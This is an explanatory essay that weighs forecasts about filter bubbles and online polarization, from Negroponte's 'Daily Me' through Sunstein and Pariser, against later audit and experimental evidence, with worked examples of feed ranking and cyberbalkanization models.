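# How well early predictions about algorithmic personalization held up against later evidence

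## Terms and the chain of claims behind the forecasts

Algorithmic personalization is the automated selection or ordering of content for an individual user, based on recorded or inferred information about that user. Search engines, social media feeds, video sites and news apps all use it to some degree. Between the mid-1990s and 2011, several writers warned that it would confine people to agreeable information, divide the public and make consensus harder to reach. The best known were the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser, who popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011.

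The warning became widely known. Bruns recounts in *Filter bubble* (2019) that Barack Obama repeated a version of it in a farewell speech as US president in 2017, and that "living in a filter bubble" became a stock accusation against politicians and journalists. Yet researchers who looked for the effect often found little. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, found "no support for the filter bubble hypothesis". In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported that cutting such sources by about a third for three months had no measurable effect on political attitudes. More recent evidence is mixed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, moved some opinions to the right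 but left hostility between the parties roughly unchanged. These results are easier to reconcile if the forecast is treated as several separate claims, because a study can undermine one of them without affecting the others.

### How a ranking system personalizes

Most people never reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs, so the order of the posts decides much of what anyone sees. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described how platforms produce that order in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Simplified, it goes like this:

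1. A fast first pass cuts everything available down to a few hundred candidate posts.
2. The system gathers signals about the user: whom the user follows and talks to, what the user has watched, liked or skipped, and facts such as language and location. Past behavior counts for most. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.
3. For each candidate, the system predicts how likely this user is to respond, by looking at how similar users responded to similar posts.
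4. It sorts the candidates by predicted response, then makes adjustments, for instance so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen.

Platforms usually predict several responses at once and add them up. In outline, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,p),$$

where $a$ runs over possible actions (like, reply, share, block), $P$ is the predicted probability of each, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives it. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with half the chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.35 and goes higher. The weights therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders rarely know them. When X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, it showed a model that reads a user's history and predicts likes, replies,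 blocks, mutes and other reactions, but the company kept the weights to itself, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Nobody can work out from that code alone whether the feed favors one kind of politics.

The procedure makes no reference to politics, and Bruns saw this as a flaw in the forecast. Most people's Facebook contacts are a mixture of relatives, colleagues and people who share a hobby, so it was unclear how the system would know which of them are political allies. The objection looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because patterns in behavior can substitute for facts that nobody supplied. Some Netflix users complained that the service matched film thumbnails to their race, which it had never asked about. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier that estimated the political leaning of every active adult user in the United States. Measurements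 are still needed to establish whether ranking systems use such patterns to narrow what people see.

### Echo chambers without filter bubbles

Two distinctions apply to all the evidence. The first is between *exposure*, what a service shows a person, and *engagement*, what the person then clicks, watches, likes or shares. The second is between an *algorithmic feed*, which a ranking system orders, and a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

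An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own. The term leaves the cause open. It may be *selective exposure*, people's own tendency to choose content that agrees with them, or *homophily*, their tendency to connect with others like themselves, or an algorithm. A *filter bubble* is narrower: it is a narrowing of what a person sees that automated personalization causes. (Reviewers still argue over the exact boundaries.)

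Dana, a hypothetical conservative user, follows fifty accounts on a service with a chronological feed. Forty-five of them are conservative, and all fifty post equally often, so 90% of the posts Dana sees come from conservative accounts. Dana followed some of the accounts for their politics and the others because friends run them. On this service, Dana is in an echo chamber that no algorithm helped create.

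Suppose the service now switches Dana to an algorithmic feed. If the like-minded share rises from 90% to 97%, the extra seven points are a filter bubble. If it falls to 80% because the system mixes in popular posts from elsewhere, the algorithm has widened Dana's view, although Dana is still in an echo chamber. To find a filter bubble, one therefore has to compare what a person sees with what the same person would have seen without the personalization.

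A study of Google Search found something close to Dana's case. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded volunteers' search results and the sites they went on to visit. They scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The volunteers' own choices divided them more than the search engine did. In 2020, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.037 in the results Google showed them and 0.134 in their browsing as a whole. Summarizing earlier work in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues still described the evidence for filter bubbles on Google and YouTube as slight.

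Comparing the two feeds can understate the filter bubble, because the algorithm may already have influenced whom a user follows. In the X experiment, users on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching back to the chronological feed. If an algorithm had suggested ten of Dana's forty-five conservative accounts the year before, posts from those ten would appear in Dana's chronological feed too, and the comparison would miss that part of the algorithm's effect.

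### The five links

The full forecast runs from the design of a website to the condition of a country. It needs five things to be true:

1. Services tailor content heavily to each user.
2. The tailoring narrows the range of views a person meets.
3. The algorithm, more than the person's own choice, causes the narrowing.
4. Narrower exposure changes people's attitudes.
5. Society as a whole becomes more divided and less able to agree.

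This makes it a compound forecast, one that comes true only if several separate claims are all true. Such forecasts are less likely than they sound. Someone who gave each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should have given the whole forecast a chance of $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

The last link in the chain, a more divided society, can also have other causes. Party leaders or cable television could divide a country that had no personalized feeds, so greater division is not by itself evidence that the forecasters were right. Link 3 matters most for anyone hoping to fix the problem, because a redesigned algorithm will not undo much of the narrowing if people's own choices cause most of it.

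Research on "the filter bubble" has not always distinguished these claims. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), examined 40 empirical studies and found that researchers had looked for the bubble in what the system recommends, in what users do with the recommendations, and in what users come to prefer. A study of recommendations bears on links 1 and 2, while a study of preferences is closer to link 4, so the two can reach opposite conclusions about the filter bubble and both be right.

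Link 1 is the easiest to test. In an audit, researchers send the same query from different accounts, or give test accounts different histories, and compare the results. This gives them tight control over the conditions, but a test account only imitates a person, and real people type their own queries.

Testing link 2 requires records of what people see. Surveys are a poor source because, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024) explains, respondents overstate their news use to look good and cannot easily recall which sites they visited. Browsing logs are better, but most include only the pages people opened and miss everything they scrolled past. Records can also mislead when they cover only some of the media a person uses. The Reuters Institute review gives the example of someone in Britain who reads only partisan newspapers but also watches the BBC. That person would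 appear to be in an echo chamber if the data covered only newspapers, but not if it covered their whole media diet.

To test link 3, researchers have to separate the system's contribution from the user's. They can record exposure and engagement for the same people, as Robertson and colleagues did, or switch the ranking off for some users and compare them with the rest. Testing link 4 requires an experiment that changes what people see and then measures what they think.

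Link 5 is the hardest to test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* that division is a property of a population. An experiment on a few thousand feeds leaves the surrounding society as it was, so the evidence has to come mostly from long-run trends. If personalized media drove people apart, for example, division should have grown faster among heavy internet users than among people who barely use the internet. But many other things change over twenty years, and politicians who adapt to social media can affect people who never log in. Computer models can show that a mechanism *would* divide a population under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold.

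"More divided" also has more than one meaning. *Ideological polarization* is disagreement about issues. *Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Researchers usually measure this gap with a "feeling thermometer", on which a person who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. One kind of polarization can change without the other, since people may come to dislike their opponents more without disagreeing with them more.

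### How to read the experiments

Links 3 and 4 are claims about causes, which correlations cannot settle. People with strong views seek out like-minded content, so a survey that finds strong views among people who see such content cannot show which produced the other. *Random assignment* avoids this problem by letting chance decide whose feed changes. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in age, party, temperament and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. Any later difference between them then comes from the feed or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

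Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 election. For one group, they ranked posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feed. Such posts made up 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers convert their results into *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

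$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average of treated group} - \text{average of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

If the thermometer gap had a standard deviation of 30 degrees (an invented figure), an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 3 degrees.

Some participants in an experiment don't stick to the feed they are assigned. In the X experiment, which assigned users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks, roughly 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned setting all or most of the time. Dropping the others could spoil the balance created by random assignment, because people who quit may differ from people who stay. Researchers therefore often report the *intention-to-treat effect*, the average difference between the groups as randomly assigned, including people who didn't comply. This usually understates the feed's effect on people who use it. If a new feed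 changes an outcome by 0.10 standard deviations among its users, but a fifth of the people assigned to it never switch and nobody in the control group does, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.08.

Every estimate also has a *confidence interval*. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning the algorithm on shifted users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the shift.

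A confidence interval that includes zero does not by itself show that there is no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. Halsey gives the example of an imaginary study of whether a deer's heart rate differs between walking and rutting. The researcher decides beforehand that a difference under 10 beats a minute is too small to matter, and the ordinary test finds no significant difference. If the whole interval lies between −10 and 10, the researcher can rule out a difference that matters. If it extends below −10, the study is inconclusive and the researcher needs data from more deer.

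"No effect found" can therefore mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, or that it was large enough to rule out effects above a given size. The Facebook result is informative because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on all eight of their main attitude measures, including affective polarization. That threshold equals 3.6 degrees on the invented thermometer scale.

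They ruled out a large effect of that particular change, which was to show less like-minded content for three months to people, many of whom had used Facebook for years. They noted that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, and that their design could not detect effects that build up over years. The X experiment gives some support to the first caution. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed some of their opinions, but users who moved the other way did not show the reverse change.

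## What was forecast between 1995 and 2011

People admired the idea of personalized news before others began to criticize it. In his 1995 bestseller *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, suggested that a reader might pay the *Boston Globe* more for ten pages than for a hundred if they were the right ten. Elon University keeps the passage in an archive of early predictions about the internet. Negroponte called this personalized newspaper "The Daily Me". It would mix headlines with news about acquaintances, people the reader would see the next day, and places the reader would soon visit.

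In another extract in the Elon University archive, Negroponte imagined that software would do the selecting. An "interface agent" would read every newspaper and news wire, catch every broadcast and put together a summary for one person. In a third passage from the archive, he wrote that the agent would have to build a model of its user and keep learning, because a questionnaire would not provide enough information. Ranking systems now learn from clicks and viewing time in much the same way.

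He did not expect people to want this every day. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer a mix he called "The Daily Us", with a crossword, some bargains and stories they had not known would interest them. Readers would turn personalization up or down with a knob like a volume control, and use a slider to shift the coverage of public affairs between the political left and right. In this passage he presents the slider as a convenience and does not raise the concern that readers might leave it at one end.

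Negroponte's prediction covers only link 1, the tailoring itself, and he was cautious about timing. He thought software would soon sort stories by their labels, but that agents that read whole stories belonged to the "distant future". In his prediction, readers also controlled the filter. Much of the later argument was about whether they would keep that control and how they would use it if they did.

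Some of his colleagues had already worried about that. Simson Garfinkel, a technology writer, recalled in Boston Review that the first version of the Daily Me ran on a Media Lab monitor in the 1980s, and that the lab's researchers and sponsors discussed what would happen if self-selection went too far. They concluded that nobody would buy such a paper unless it carried some articles that every reader saw.

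### Global village or cyberbalkans

In the mid-1990s, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT's business school thought the internet might divide the world rather than turn it into the "global village" that many people hoped for. An early version of their paper won a prize at a conference in December 1996, and *Electronic Communities* (1997) set out the full argument.

One early forecast started from people's limited time. In a small town, the butcher, the brewer and the baker deal with one another because they live there. The internet lets the baker spend the same hours with other bakers, learning more about bread and less about everything else. Faster connections do not help, because people can only read so much. In May 1996 AltaVista, then a leading search engine, had indexed more than 33 million pages and articles, and reading a single month's additions would have taken over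 five years.

Whether this divides people depends on what they want. Suppose a woman has time for ten regular contacts and lives in a town where half the residents share her politics, so about five of the ten disagree with her. Online she can choose her contacts, so the number who disagree falls to two if she wants eight who agree with her, and rises to seven if she wants only three. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson used a mathematical model to prove more generally that people's contact narrows when their tastes are narrower than their surroundings and widens when their tastes are broader.

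They kept their forecast conditional throughout, giving no date or probability and writing that "no single scenario is inevitable". They even saw advantages in some kinds of narrowing, since oceanographers who conferred over computer networks published more papers than others. They worried more about politics. The tools that connected particle physicists and *Star Trek* fans also connected militia members, whose conversations with each other could make their views more extreme. People who screened out whatever they disliked might lose touch with opposing arguments, and the loss of shared experience "may be harmful" to democracies.

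Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson focused mostly on filtering by personal choice, but they also noticed that it could happen "with or without" people's "foreknowledge and consent". *The New York Times* was about to offer customized news through the Netscape browser, and a website called Firefly recommended music by comparing a user's tastes with those of similar users. Tastes could also narrow in response to what the filters delivered, so that someone with a general interest in wine might end up caring only about fine burgundies. By early 1997 they had described, in a few paragraphs, most of what people later feared from algorithms, though they treated it as an addition to their argument about preferences.

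### Sunstein's two requirements

In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein warned the public of this possibility. He made the same case in a *Boston Review* essay, "The Daily We". A third version, in *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001), sets out the reasoning step by step.

Sunstein imagined that everybody had Negroponte's Daily Me. He thought a democracy would then lose two things it needs: exposure to subjects and opinions that people did not choose in advance, and some common experiences. Newspapers and television had supplied both, despite their faults. Someone who buys a city paper for the sports pages may also read a story about Germany, and millions of people who watch the same evening news have something to talk about. He compared these media to a public street, where a person on the way to the shops may run into a protest.

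Sunstein's examples of personalization show how different the web was then. In most of them, people told the service what they wanted. On Zatso.com, users picked the topics for a "personal newscast", and the head of the search engine Excite boasted that 43% of its users had customized their pages. TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programs, was an exception, but Sunstein paid little attention to the difference. He mainly feared selective exposure with better tools.

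Link 4, the step from exposure to attitudes, relied on *group polarization*. People who lean the same way on an issue tend to lean further that way after discussing it together. Sunstein reported that researchers had found this in more than a dozen countries. French citizens, for example, became more critical of American intentions on economic aid after talking about it.

He gave two explanations, both with strong experimental support. The first is that people want the group to think well of them, so they adjust toward what seems to be its dominant view. The second is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favor. For example, suppose five neighbors each mildly favor a tax cut, and each knows three arguments for it and one against, none of which the others know. After they share these arguments, each knows fifteen for and five against. The margin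 in favor has grown from two to ten, and all five are more convinced, even though nobody lied or bullied anyone.

Sunstein reasoned that if many such groups form, they drift apart, and a country made up of them will struggle to solve shared problems. False beliefs can also spread within a group as members copy one another, which he called a *cascade*. His most serious example was Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, who came across websites denying that HIV causes AIDS and helped spread their doubts in a country where about a fifth of adults carried the virus.

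There was much less evidence on how people used the web. Sunstein had looked at sixty political websites and found that only nine linked to sites on the opposing side, while thirty-five linked to like-minded sites. He had not measured which links readers followed. He also pointed out that the ten television programs most popular with black Americans hardly overlapped with the ten most popular with white Americans, even though television was not personalized.

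### What Sunstein committed himself to

Sunstein was very confident in parts of the 2001 essay. He wrote that this kind of polarization was "occurring every day on the Internet", and that unlimited consumer choice in communications would cause serious problems "by a kind of iron logic of social interactions". Elsewhere he was more guarded, saying that many people were using the internet to broaden their horizons and that private choices might still produce more exposure to new ideas. He added that extremism is sometimes right, as with the antislavery movement, which was extreme in its day.

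After publication, Sunstein stressed the book's more cautious claims. The journalist James Fallows reviewed it for *The New York Review of Books*, and in the exchange that followed (Sunstein and Fallows 2002), Sunstein explained that the Daily Me was a thought experiment. He said he believed that "numerous people" were narrowing their horizons online, but had not suggested that most were. Fallows replied that he was relieved to hear the problem might not be so serious.

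In *Disease and Cure?*, the legal scholar L. A. Powe (2003) reported that Sunstein had retreated further, now saying he had described only what could happen. In an afterword to the paperback, Sunstein also called the internet good for democracy on balance. Powe concluded that the book had become a warning about a harm "that has yet to occur". Sunstein went further in a later book on the same theme, writing that "my central claims are not empirical" (quoted in *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, Los Angeles Review of Books).

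That is hard to reconcile with "occurring every day". On the most charitable reading, Sunstein was sure that talking only to like-minded people makes views more extreme, but he did not know how many people would do that. He said in the afterword that this second question needed more research. But the danger to the country depends on that number. A few thousand militia members radicalizing one another would be a problem for the police, but it would not stop a nation of hundreds of millions from agreeing on a budget. "Numerous people" could mean a few thousand or a large part of the country, so almost any later finding could be made to fit.

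### The critics of 2001

In replies to "The Daily We" printed in *Boston Review*, several writers doubted that the narrowing was happening. Garfinkel replied that the web gave him more chance encounters than before. When he typed "Simson" into eBay, he discovered an artist called Dana Simson and a nineteenth-century German maker of bayonets. He blamed the fragmentation of audiences on growth in the amount that people wrote and published, which would have happened anyway.

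Yet Garfinkel also noticed that Amazon recommended only books like the ones he had already bought, whereas a physical bookstore showed him hundreds he would never have looked for. This supports the other side, but he was not worried, because Amazon was losing sales by it and he could spend his money elsewhere. His reasoning amounted to a forecast that competition would push companies toward variety, which assumes that customers notice what they are missing.

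The sociologist Michael Schudson thought Sunstein had overestimated the media, and in a reply in Boston Review he called the concern "not misplaced" but "exaggerated". He argued that most of what Americans share comes from life outside the media: school, public holidays, fast food, illness. He also doubted that the past had been more united, because a century earlier it had been easier for Democrats to avoid Republicans and for Protestants to avoid Catholics. Schudson's objection is to link 5, and it could hold even if everyone's news became completely personalized.

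Iyengar was the only one of these critics to present an experiment. *Cynicism and Choice* described a Stanford University project that put the speeches, advertisements and party platforms of the two main presidential candidates of 2000 on a compact disc. The researchers mailed it to a random sample of adults, and the disc logged, with the participants' knowledge, which pages they opened and for how long. Participants favored their own party's candidate only slightly, although Sunstein's argument implied that Democrats would spend their time on Al Gore and Republicans on George W. Bush. They chose much more by topic. People exposed to high medical costs read more about health care, and they read both candidates on it.

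This was better evidence of how people choose than anything Sunstein had, but the disc gave everyone both candidates' material. On the web, a partisan could go to a site where the other candidate never appeared. Iyengar, a political scientist, also criticized the comparison with the past. He wrote that most Americans had got their news from local television, which showed a lot of violent crime and very little debate.

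In *Different Media*, Jacobs thought other points of view were hard to escape in a varied society, except for a few people who had already shut themselves off from them. Powe was also skeptical of Sunstein's proposed remedy, which was for partisan websites to link to their opponents, voluntarily if possible and by law if necessary. Powe answered that democracy must already be in good shape if a link one click away could keep it healthy.

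Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, gave the fullest reply in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). He argued that the internet should be compared with the mass media of the twentieth century, which a few owners controlled, rather than with an ideal public square. Websites did cluster by interest and politics, but widely read sites picked up material from smaller ones, so important stories could still reach a broad public.

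### Pariser and the invisible editor

By 2010, the question of who did the filtering had changed. On December 4, 2009, Google announced that it would personalize results even for people who were not logged in. Eli Pariser, then board president of the progressive campaign group MoveOn.org, told IOL in *The Net's bubble-burster* (2011) that he had come to regard that date as the tipping point. His book *The Filter Bubble* appeared in May 2011. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he defined the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", built for each person by the filters of Facebook, Google, Yahoo News and others.

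In his widely watched talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, Pariser made three claims about these filters. The first was that they were everywhere. An engineer had told him that Google used 57 signals, including the type of computer and its location, to tailor results even for logged-out users. The second was that users did not decide what got in, and the third was that they could not see what was left out. Unlike readers of a partisan newspaper, who know it is partisan, people looking at a page of search results have no second page to compare it with.

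Negroponte and Pariser both described software that studies a person and picks the news. Negroponte's reader could adjust it with a knob and a slider, but Pariser's had no such controls and might not know that the software was choosing at all. Sunstein had worried that people would use their new control badly, whereas Pariser thought they were losing it. He said the old editors had given way to "algorithmic ones" that lacked the sense of public duty newspapers had slowly developed since about 1915. He asked the engineers in the room, some of them from Google and Facebook, to build that duty into their code and to give users some say.

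Pariser supported this with stories, including one about his own Facebook feed. He was a progressive who made a point of following conservatives, and he noticed that they had disappeared from his feed. Facebook had "edited them out" because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. This is the clearest example of a filter bubble in the talk, since the system removed people he had chosen to follow. But it removed them in response to his own clicks, so the system's contribution is hard to separate from his.

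Eli Pariser's two search examples became better known. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he had two friends search Google for "BP". One got links about investing in the company and the other got news of the spill. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *The Filter Bubble* (2010), he said the difference "presumably" came from their earlier searches. In early 2011, during the uprising in Egypt, he asked friends to search for "Egypt" and send him screenshots of the results. The first page of results for one friend, Scott, was full of links about the protests, while the first page for another, Daniel, did not mention them.

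These examples are evidence for link 1 at most. Two people's results can differ because of where they are or when they search, and Pariser had no way to tell whether such factors or a profile of their interests caused the differences. That was left to later audits. The examples also don't show anybody getting agreeable results. A page about BP's share price is no more left-wing or right-wing than one about its oil spill. In an extract published by GOOD, *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding From You*, Pariser describes the two women whose results he had compared as progressives from the East Coast. If their results differed that much, he wrote, imagine the difference for an elderly Republican in Texas. But the two women got different pages despite having the same politics, which suggests that something other than politics caused the difference.

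Eli Pariser was tentative about the political effects of personalization. He wrote that a search for "stem cells" might give opposite results to scientists and to activists who opposed the research, and that "proof of climate change" might look different to an environmentalist and an oil executive. His publisher, Penguin Random House, was also careful, saying that personalization "could leave us all in an isolated, echoing world". Journalists sometimes presented the prediction as a certainty. Brooke Gladstone, introducing him on the radio in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, summarized his view as the internet "forcing us into echo chambers".

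In the talk, Pariser worried that citizens would miss important or uncomfortable news because the filters fed them "information junk food". The talk contains no prediction that people would take more extreme positions or come to dislike the other party more. The full forecast, that algorithms would enclose people and thereby divide the country, largely combines Pariser's account of the filter with Sunstein's account of the division.

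| | Negroponte, 1995 | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996–97 | Sunstein, 2001 | Pariser, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heavy tailoring | Yes, and welcome | Yes, beginning | Yes, arriving fast | Yes, already here |
| 2. Narrower range of views | Up to the reader | Only if people want it | Yes, for "many" | Yes |
| 3. Algorithm the main cause | No | No, mainly preferences | No, mainly consumer choice | Yes |
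| 4. Attitudes change | Not discussed | Possible | Yes, in like-minded groups | Hardly discussed |
| 5. Society more divided | Not discussed | Possible and avoidable | Serious danger | Democracy "could" suffer |
| Deadline | None | None | None | None |

### What the experts expected

In the autumn of 2004, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University surveyed people about a forecast with a deadline, and a deadline makes a forecast easier to judge right or wrong. Pew emailed a list of technology experts and social analysts and asked them to pass the invitation on. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports answers from 1,286 people. About half had been online before 1993, and roughly a third worked at academic institutions. They were not a random sample, so the survey's percentages describe only these respondents and have no margin of error.

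The survey's "Politics" section included a statement close to Sunstein's warning. According to this statement, by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that screened out information challenging their political and social views. This would polarize debate further and make it "difficult or impossible to develop meaningful consensus on public problems". Only 32% agreed, while 37% disagreed, 13% challenged the premise and 18% did not answer. Among those who answered, about 39% agreed.

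The experts did not collectively foresee filter bubbles. In this group, 50% rejected or disputed the prediction and 32% accepted it. The prediction was also about how people would use the internet and did not mention algorithms, so even the 32% had agreed to something closer to selective exposure than to a filter bubble.

The wording probably lowered the number who agreed. One respondent complained that the questions usually took the form of A causing B and B causing C, and asked what to answer if A and B seemed likely but C did not. The statement on politics combined several predictions in this way. If each of three steps had a 70% chance, the chance of all three would be only about 34%. The same respondent pointed to the nineteenth century and wondered whether there had ever been a "meaningful consensus" to lose.

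Others had substantive reasons. Jorge Reina Schement, who directed an information-policy institute at Penn State University, expected polarization to continue, but he attributed it to differences in people's values and thought the internet would only help it along. Another respondent pointed out that the United States had developed with a partisan press. Fox and colleagues noted that an October 2004 Pew study had found that internet users were not shutting themselves in echo chambers.

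The same people were much gloomier about extremists. Of them, 48% agreed with the statement that groups of zealots in politics and religion, and groups advocating violence, would "solidify" and grow by 2014 as tight personal networks flourished online, while 22% disagreed, 11% challenged the statement and 19% gave no answer. Elon University's *The 2004 Surveys* collects their reasons. Robert Lessman, a consultant, wrote that "nutcases" who would once have been isolated could now meet in real time, and expected nothing good to come of it. Barry Wellman, of the University of Toronto, thought people exaggerated such fears. He called the internet "leaky" and said friends, email and search engines would keep exposing people to other opinions. Eszter Hargittai, of Northwestern University, saw little evidence either way and said it would be hard to show that the internet had changed anyone who was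 not already heading in that direction.

The two results are consistent because the internet can help a small minority organize without changing the majority's news diet. B. Keith Fulton, an executive at the telephone company Verizon, made this point when he said that "crazy folk will find crazy folk" but the masses would go to sources they trusted. The same outcome is possible in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, where people with narrow tastes can separate while people with broad tastes mix. The 48% therefore doesn't support a forecast about the whole public.

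Respondents to the 2004 survey also considered a more optimistic statement, that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks by 2014 and thereby strengthen trust in society. Of these respondents, 39% agreed, 20% disagreed, and an unusually large 27% challenged the statement. More respondents accepted this optimistic account of the internet's effect on society than accepted Sunstein's.

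### What they said they had missed

Pew and Elon ran further surveys with different groups of volunteers, and in 2020 they checked how some of the predictions had turned out. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reports that 56% of respondents in 2007–08 disagreed with a scenario in which people had become much more tolerant by 2020, largely because of the internet and the wider contact it brought. In that scenario, the signs of greater tolerance included declining violence and fewer hate crimes.

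That answer was more pessimistic than the one from 2004, but people who expected tolerance to stay the same, or to rise for reasons unrelated to the internet, would also have disagreed. The two surveys also had different respondents and opposite wording, so the change from 32% to 56% does not show that experts had become more pessimistic. Nor had they turned against the internet in general, since 81% of respondents in 2009–10 agreed that it would make people more intelligent by 2020.

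Vogels and colleagues then interviewed a few of the original respondents, so the answers record individual views but cannot show how common those views were. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had written in 2007–08 that the internet was strengthening the extremes and shrinking the middle. She was very confident because she had studied arguments in online communities for her doctorate ten years earlier. In 2020 she said events had still surprised her. She had thought polarization could escalate only with the social disconnection of online spaces, and had not foreseen how far people would split into separate realities in person.

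Boese also said that "algorithmic personalization" was not yet a powerful social force when she made her forecast, which she had based on what she knew, discussion forums and cable news. She later blamed much of the division on television, particularly Fox News, and said algorithmic feeds amplified what it began. If she is right about the order of events, a forecaster could have correctly predicted the division but been wrong about its cause. She also thought the record on tolerance was mixed, because acceptance of gay marriage had spread very quickly through the United States.

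Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, had taken the optimistic side in the debate about intelligence. In 2020 he said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. In the 2000s, he and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a way to get information, through blogs and news feeds. It turned out to be mainly a place where people dealt with one another, and it readily made them angry. He and his colleagues had also assumed that helping marginalized groups to connect was good in itself, forgetting that some groups are marginal because they do harm.

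Sunstein's argument about like-minded groups included a social motive, the wish to be well thought of. But most of the early debate was about which articles and arguments would reach people, and a person can read both sides every day and still come to loathe one of them. Cascio recalled that some people in those years also feared Google would make everybody think alike by organizing the world's information.

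## Models of how online communities divide

Most early forecasters argued from anecdotes and small samples. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson used a mathematical model, so readers can check which assumptions their warning about "cyberbalkans", an internet of separate communities, depended on. In this kind of model, the modeler decides what people in an imagined society want and whom they can reach, then works out what happens using algebra or a computer simulation.

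### Why wider access can narrow contact

People in the model have *knowledge profiles*, which list how much they know about each topic. They start out knowing one topic and learn about others from their contacts. *Access* is the number of people someone can reach, and *channels* are the contacts they have time for. The internet greatly increases access but leaves the number of channels roughly unchanged.

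Suppose a population has equal numbers of bakers, butchers, brewers and cheesemakers. Everyone has four channels and prefers people in their own trade. A baker who can reach only four people, one from each trade, keeps in touch with all of them. Counting what she knew already, she has two units of knowledge about baking and one about each other trade, or (2, 1, 1, 1). A butcher in the same position has (1, 2, 1, 1). Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two profiles, which is 1 when the profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they do not overlap at all. Here it is

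$$S = \frac{P_1 \cdot P_2}{\|P_1\|\,\|P_2\|} = \frac{2+2+1+1}{\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{7}} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

If she can reach eight people, about two of them will be bakers. She picks both and has two channels left for the other three trades. The averages work out as follows:

| People within reach | Contacts in own trade | Similarity of baker and butcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
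| 8 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |

Wider access at first brings people in different trades together. But once a baker can reach more people than she has time for, she has to choose, and each fellow baker she adds takes the place of someone else. In *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, the 2005 version of their paper, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson explain this as a simple game. Whenever two people in the same trade come within reach of each other, each drops a contact from another trade to make room. This doesn't require anyone to dislike people in other trades.

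Even a mild preference for one's own trade has an effect. If everyone can reach the whole population, reserves one channel for their own trade and fills the other three at random, the similarity is 0.57. If everyone instead wants one contact from each trade, it stays at 0.86 however many people they can reach. This taste for variety reverses the result for a baker from a village of bakers and a butcher from a village of butchers, whose similarity rises from 0 to 0.86 when they go online.

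A second measure, the *index of balkanized affiliation*, compares groups instead of pairs of people. For two communities with member lists $M_1$ and $M_2$, it is

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{|M_1 \cap M_2|^2}{|M_1|\,|M_2|},$$

and for more communities it is the average over all pairs. If a gardening forum and a cycling forum have ten members each and share six of them, the index is 1 − 36/100, or 0.64. If they share only two, it rises to 0.96. It is 0 when everyone belongs to both and 1 when nobody does.

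Different measures of division can move in opposite directions. In one of Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's examples, twelve people go from contacting anyone to contacting only their own type. The affiliation index rises from 0.49 to 1, but a separate index, which measures how scattered information is, falls from 0.91 to 0.81 because knowledge of each topic collects in one group.

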